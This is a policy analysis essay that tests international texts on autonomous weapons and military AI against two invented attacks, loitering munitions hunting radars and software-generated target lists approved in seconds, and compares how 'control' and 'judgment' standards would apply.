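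In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, says the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a person or a machine decides. By late November 2026, almost nine months after the strike on Minab, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

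## Two attacks tested against every text

Most of the texts describe the human role in a few general words, so they are easier to compare by applying them to particular attacks. The two attacks below, including all their numbers, are invented.

In the first attack, a crew launches ten loitering munitions into a district measuring 20 by 20 kilometres. The munitions search for up to four hours for the signal of one type of air-defence radar, and each dives onto the first match it finds. A munition that finds no match in that time destroys itself. The crew has no radio link to the munitions after launch. The crew expects about twelve such radars, nine in open country and three beside houses, but the radars move and nobody knows where they are now.

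In the second attack, software proposes 1,000 buildings as targets within 24 hours. An officer approves each one before a guided missile strikes it. Five officers working eight hours each have 2,400 minutes in total, or 2.4 minutes per target, and twenty officers have 9.6 minutes per target. If the officers spend half their time on other work, these figures fall to 1.2 and 4.8 minutes.

Spending half an hour on each target would take 63 officers working on this full time, or 125 working on it half time. At 20 seconds per target, the pace officers reportedly kept in Gaza, one person could approve the whole list in under six hours.

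### The answers side by side

The law of armed conflict applies to both attacks in any case. The table gives what each text adds to it.

| Text | Ten munitions | A thousand approved targets | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | Covers it; permits it if the weapon has passed senior review or has a waiver, and the search keeps to the time and area the commander intends | Covers the guided missiles but probably not the software; permits it without senior review | Pentagon officials before fielding, then commanders |
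| Article 36's proposal | Covers it; probably forbids it, because the crew knows too little about each site | Covers it; permits it only if officers have adequate information about each attack | Nobody yet; governments and courts if it became law |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Covers it if the munition uses AI; permits it with appropriate care, legal review, testing and safeguards | Covers it; permits it on the same conditions, with training against automation bias | Each endorsing government |
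| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | Covers it if the munition uses AI; permits it with human oversight | Covers it; permits it with oversight that allows for limits on people's time | Each endorsing government |
| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | Covers it if the munition uses AI; permits it with "appropriate" human involvement | Covers it; permits it on the same condition | Each endorsing government |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 | Covers it if the munition uses AI; permits it with involvement that suits the context | Covers it; permits it if the software supports human judgment without replacing it | Each endorsing government |
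| General Assembly resolution 80/57, 2025 | Covers the subject but sets no conditions | Does not cover it; a separate resolution deals with military AI in general terms | Nobody |
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | Covers it; permits it if the crew can anticipate and limit the effects, with limits on targets, time, area and number of strikes | Does not cover it | Each state |
| Geneva report, September 2026 | Covers it; permits it with control and human judgment, if people can understand the likely effects | Does not cover it | Each state |
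| OpenAI's contract, 2026 | Covers it only if OpenAI's model directs the munitions; forbids that if law or policy requires human control | Covers it if OpenAI's model draws up the list; permits it for lawful purposes | The Pentagon, though OpenAI could terminate the contract |

Only Article 36's proposal would probably forbid the first attack, and no government has adopted that proposal as law. None of the texts clearly forbids the second attack.

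### Why the larger attack escapes the stricter rules

The second attack could destroy a hundred times as many sites as the first. The Geneva texts, which have the most detailed measures on human control, still do not apply to it because an officer approves each target. The texts on military AI do apply, but their conditions are so general that a government could probably meet them with five officers as easily as with twenty.

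An earlier Geneva draft, from July 2024, came closer to covering the second attack. It extended the definition of an autonomous weapon to systems that need "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supported the extension as a guard against loopholes, and added that states must not permit any "practice in the use of force" that lacks meaningful human control. The word "practice" could cover a review room where five officers approve 1,000 targets. The December 2025 draft does not include the extension.

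Even with that extension, somebody would have had to show that the software and the missiles formed one weapon. That might be possible if the software sent approved coordinates straight to the launchers, but it would be hard if the officers passed them to a separate missile unit. Concern about token involvement has continued since the wording was dropped. In September 2026 Nigeria's delegate told the Geneva group that indirect control must not become a licence for "nominal or ineffective human involvement", according to a United Nations transcript.

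The US Department of Defense directive has a similar gap, and a broader definition of a weapon would only partly close it. It lists cueing potential targets to operators among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. If officials counted the list-making software as part of the weapon, they would have to give officers an understandable interface, and technology and data sources that relevant personnel could audit. The weapon would still be exempt from senior review, because an operator selects each target.

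OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's stricter limit would probably not stop the second attack either, since an officer is in the loop 1,000 times.

The first attack has the opposite problem, because it may fall outside the texts on military AI. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the law professor Aurel Sari describes a real weapon much like the invented one, the Israeli Harpy, which breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting. A government could argue that matching a signal to a stored library is ordinary signal processing and not AI. The argument is weaker under the US-led Declaration, whose title also includes "autonomy", but its measures concern military AI. The directive and the Geneva texts avoid this problem by defining the weapon by what it does.

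### What the crew can decide before launch

Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was classified. Before launching a Harpy, people can decide that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, build the library of radar signals, and set how closely a detected signal must match it. Only the munition can do the last task, because there is no particular radar to confirm until it finds a signal.

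Proportionality is harder, since it depends on what surrounds the actual target. Sari says that after activation the weapon could hand the decision back to a person, make the assessment itself, or break off any attack that would require an assessment it cannot make. The invented munitions cannot do the first without a link. Sari notes that the second is widely thought to be beyond current systems. The third would require the munition to detect the houses, but its receiver detects only radar pulses. On this reasoning, the crew should not launch over this district, although the same munitions might be lawful over an area that people had reliably found to be empty.

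The Red Cross reaches much the same result by different reasoning. As Sari describes its position, an attack by an autonomous weapon begins at activation, so the crew must be satisfied at that moment that every possible strike will be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time during the search. Sari thinks this requires people to complete verification before it is possible to do so. But his own account is no easier for the crew in the first attack to satisfy.

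A commander could instead estimate the harm from the operation as a whole. If each of the ten munitions hits a different one of the twelve radars at random, they will hit at least one of the three beside houses, and an average of 2.5. The commander would then weigh the harm from two or three such strikes against the advantage of destroying ten radars. The factors the United States proposed in 2020 suit this kind of calculation.

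Article 36 objects to this step. Suppose one of the three radars stands beside a crowded apartment block and matters little to the enemy's defences. A strike on it might be excessive if judged alone, yet seem acceptable if judged as a tenth of a valuable operation. Whether to judge the strike alone or as part of the operation is probably the most important legal disagreement between the two camps about the first attack, and adding the word "appropriate" or "meaningful" does not resolve it.

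### A larger area

The directive sets no maximum search area. If the district grows to 1,600 square kilometres and nothing else changes, the answer under the directive therefore stays the same, provided that the commander intends a search of that size and the reviewers approved the weapon for such surroundings.

Supporters of control find the attack harder to justify with each added square kilometre. Multiplying area by time gives a crude measure of how much the crew has to foresee. The original search covers 1,600 square-kilometre-hours and the larger one 6,400. A search of four square kilometres for ten minutes covers about 0.7, and many people on both sides would accept it if the crew had studied the ground. The measure doesn't account for who lives in the area, so it exaggerates the danger of a search over open sea.

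Ireland's delegate said in Geneva that an operator's assessment "degrades over time" as a weapon operates for longer and ranges further, according to the United Nations transcript. The debate was about weapons that people send against a group of targets they have chosen themselves. The Geneva definition leaves these weapons out, and Ireland, like Brazil, feared this would create a loophole.

Suppose the crew in the first attack sends the same ten munitions after the twelve radars of one named battalion. The chair of the Geneva group said that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, so a government could use this loophole to claim that the text no longer covered the attack. The munitions would still search for four hours without a link, and could still dive onto another unit's radar of the same type.

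The American definition is slightly stricter here because, for homing munitions, it relies on tactics and procedures that maximize the likelihood that only the chosen targets are within the seeker's view. A crew would struggle to ensure that across 400 square kilometres. Bangladesh wanted a different safeguard, the phrase "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine every target in the group.

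### People as targets

Now suppose the munitions carry cameras and search for armed people instead of radars. The directive restricts the procedure more tightly but still permits the attack after senior review. Its exemptions for defensive weapons cover only objects, so they never apply to a weapon that selects people.

The ICRC's August 2026 proposal would forbid this attack, because it bans any autonomous weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC thought that in almost any realistic battle, such a weapon would seriously risk hitting civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also feared that police forces or armed groups would acquire these weapons. The Geneva group did not include the ban in its July draft.

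The Red Cross would reject this version even with an abort link, so the proposed ban goes further than any general requirement of human control. A government could support "meaningful human control" and still oppose the ban if it believed a supervised weapon could recognise a surrender.

If the software's list named 1,000 people instead of 1,000 buildings, hardly any answer in the table would change. The ICRC's ban would not apply, because officers would choose the targets. Yet a person's status can change within seconds, and an officer with 72 seconds per name would be unlikely to find out whether a suspected fighter was really a cook. Rules that depend on whether a machine or a person selects the target are weakest in this case.

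### A working abort link

A link between the crew and the munitions would change the assessment of the first attack more under "control" than under "judgment". Under the directive, the munitions would become operator-supervised autonomous weapons, but they would still need the same senior review because attacking radars is not one of the exempt defensive roles. The link would also let the crew respond to a ceasefire or new intelligence, which would make the attack easier to defend under Article 36's approach.

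How much the link helps depends on what the operator can see. If it shows only where each munition is, it is useful in a ceasefire, but the operator cannot see the families beside a radar. If it carries video, one person may have to watch ten screens and react in the seconds between a munition matching a target and diving at it. The link would meet Norway's demand for a capacity to act on new judgments, but it would not guarantee that anyone had the facts needed to make one.

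The enemy may also jam the link. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that people expect autonomous weapons to be useful where communications are degraded or denied. Requiring a working link throughout every attack would therefore exclude these weapons from some of the places where armed forces most want them. A munition could return or destroy itself when it lost contact, but then the enemy could defeat it with a jammer.

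In the second attack, a link to the missiles would add little under either phrase unless somebody went on checking the targets after launch.

### What the texts share and where they differ

All the texts except the contract are compatible with leaving legal responsibility with people, and none of them sets a maximum search area or a minimum time for approving a target. They differ first in what they govern. The American directive mainly governs the weapon, Article 36's proposal governs the individual attack, and the Declaration and the REAIM texts govern a state's use of AI. The Geneva report deals with the use of autonomous weapons, and OpenAI's contract covers one supplier's models.

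The decisive moment therefore varies too. For the munitions, American officials do most of their checking months or years before the attack, and the commander's judgment at launch may be the last human decision. Article 36 wants a person to judge each attack when it happens. The Geneva report is compatible with both approaches, because states disagree about whether indirect control can end at launch. In the second attack, everyone can identify the moment of approval, but the important choices may have come earlier, when somebody decided how many officers to assign.

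The texts are equally unclear about who is responsible. The directive refers to "commanders and operators" and names the senior officials who must approve a weapon. Article 36 focuses on the people who plan and carry out an attack. The Geneva drafts refer to control by "human beings", which could include an engineer who set a limit long before the war. For the second attack, none of the texts specifies whether responsibility for a rushed review falls on the officer who approves a target, the commander who set the pace or the official who bought the software.

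A text's verbs are a poor guide to how much it requires, so a firm verb does not settle whether it permits launching the ten munitions. The directive uses "will" and binds the Pentagon, but the standard it sets is "appropriate" human judgment. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS uses "should" for its measures on control, and Türkiye understood even "must" in the September report as adding no new obligations.

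Under all the texts between states, each government would largely judge its own compliance. Austria warned in September that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law, according to the United Nations transcript.

### What each side would gain

In the first attack, the United States and other governments with radar-hunting weapons would gain most if "judgment" prevailed. They could make all the human decisions before launch, search large areas and keep using munitions where an enemy jams communications, without fitting an abort link to every weapon. Commanders would still have to estimate civilian harm, but a foreign government would find it hard to prove that a classified estimate had been careless.

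If "control" prevailed, campaigners would gain requirements that outsiders can check more easily. Engineers can test whether a munition has a link or a timer, and investigators can ask how large its search area was and how many strikes it could make. Campaigners would gain most if a lack of control made a weapon unlawful. Human Rights Watch asked for such a prohibition in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026). It accepted either "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control" because it considered the description more important than the term.

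The second attack partly reverses these advantages. An officer with 72 seconds for each target can still reject it, but would find it much harder to claim to have weighed the evidence. To take "judgment" seriously, the Pentagon would have to give its reviewers more time or a shorter list. If the text required only "control", the Pentagon might be able to cite the reject button as evidence of it.

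Campaigners therefore have a reason to keep "judgment" in any agreement, and they could use the American phrase against American practice. The United States has less to lose from "control" than its diplomats have often suggested, if the word includes limits set before launch. A government that wanted to permit both attacks would do best with a phrase that combined the two words, so that it could rely on whichever suited each attack. It would cite the crew's judgment at launch for the munitions, and the officers' power to refuse for the 1,000 buildings.
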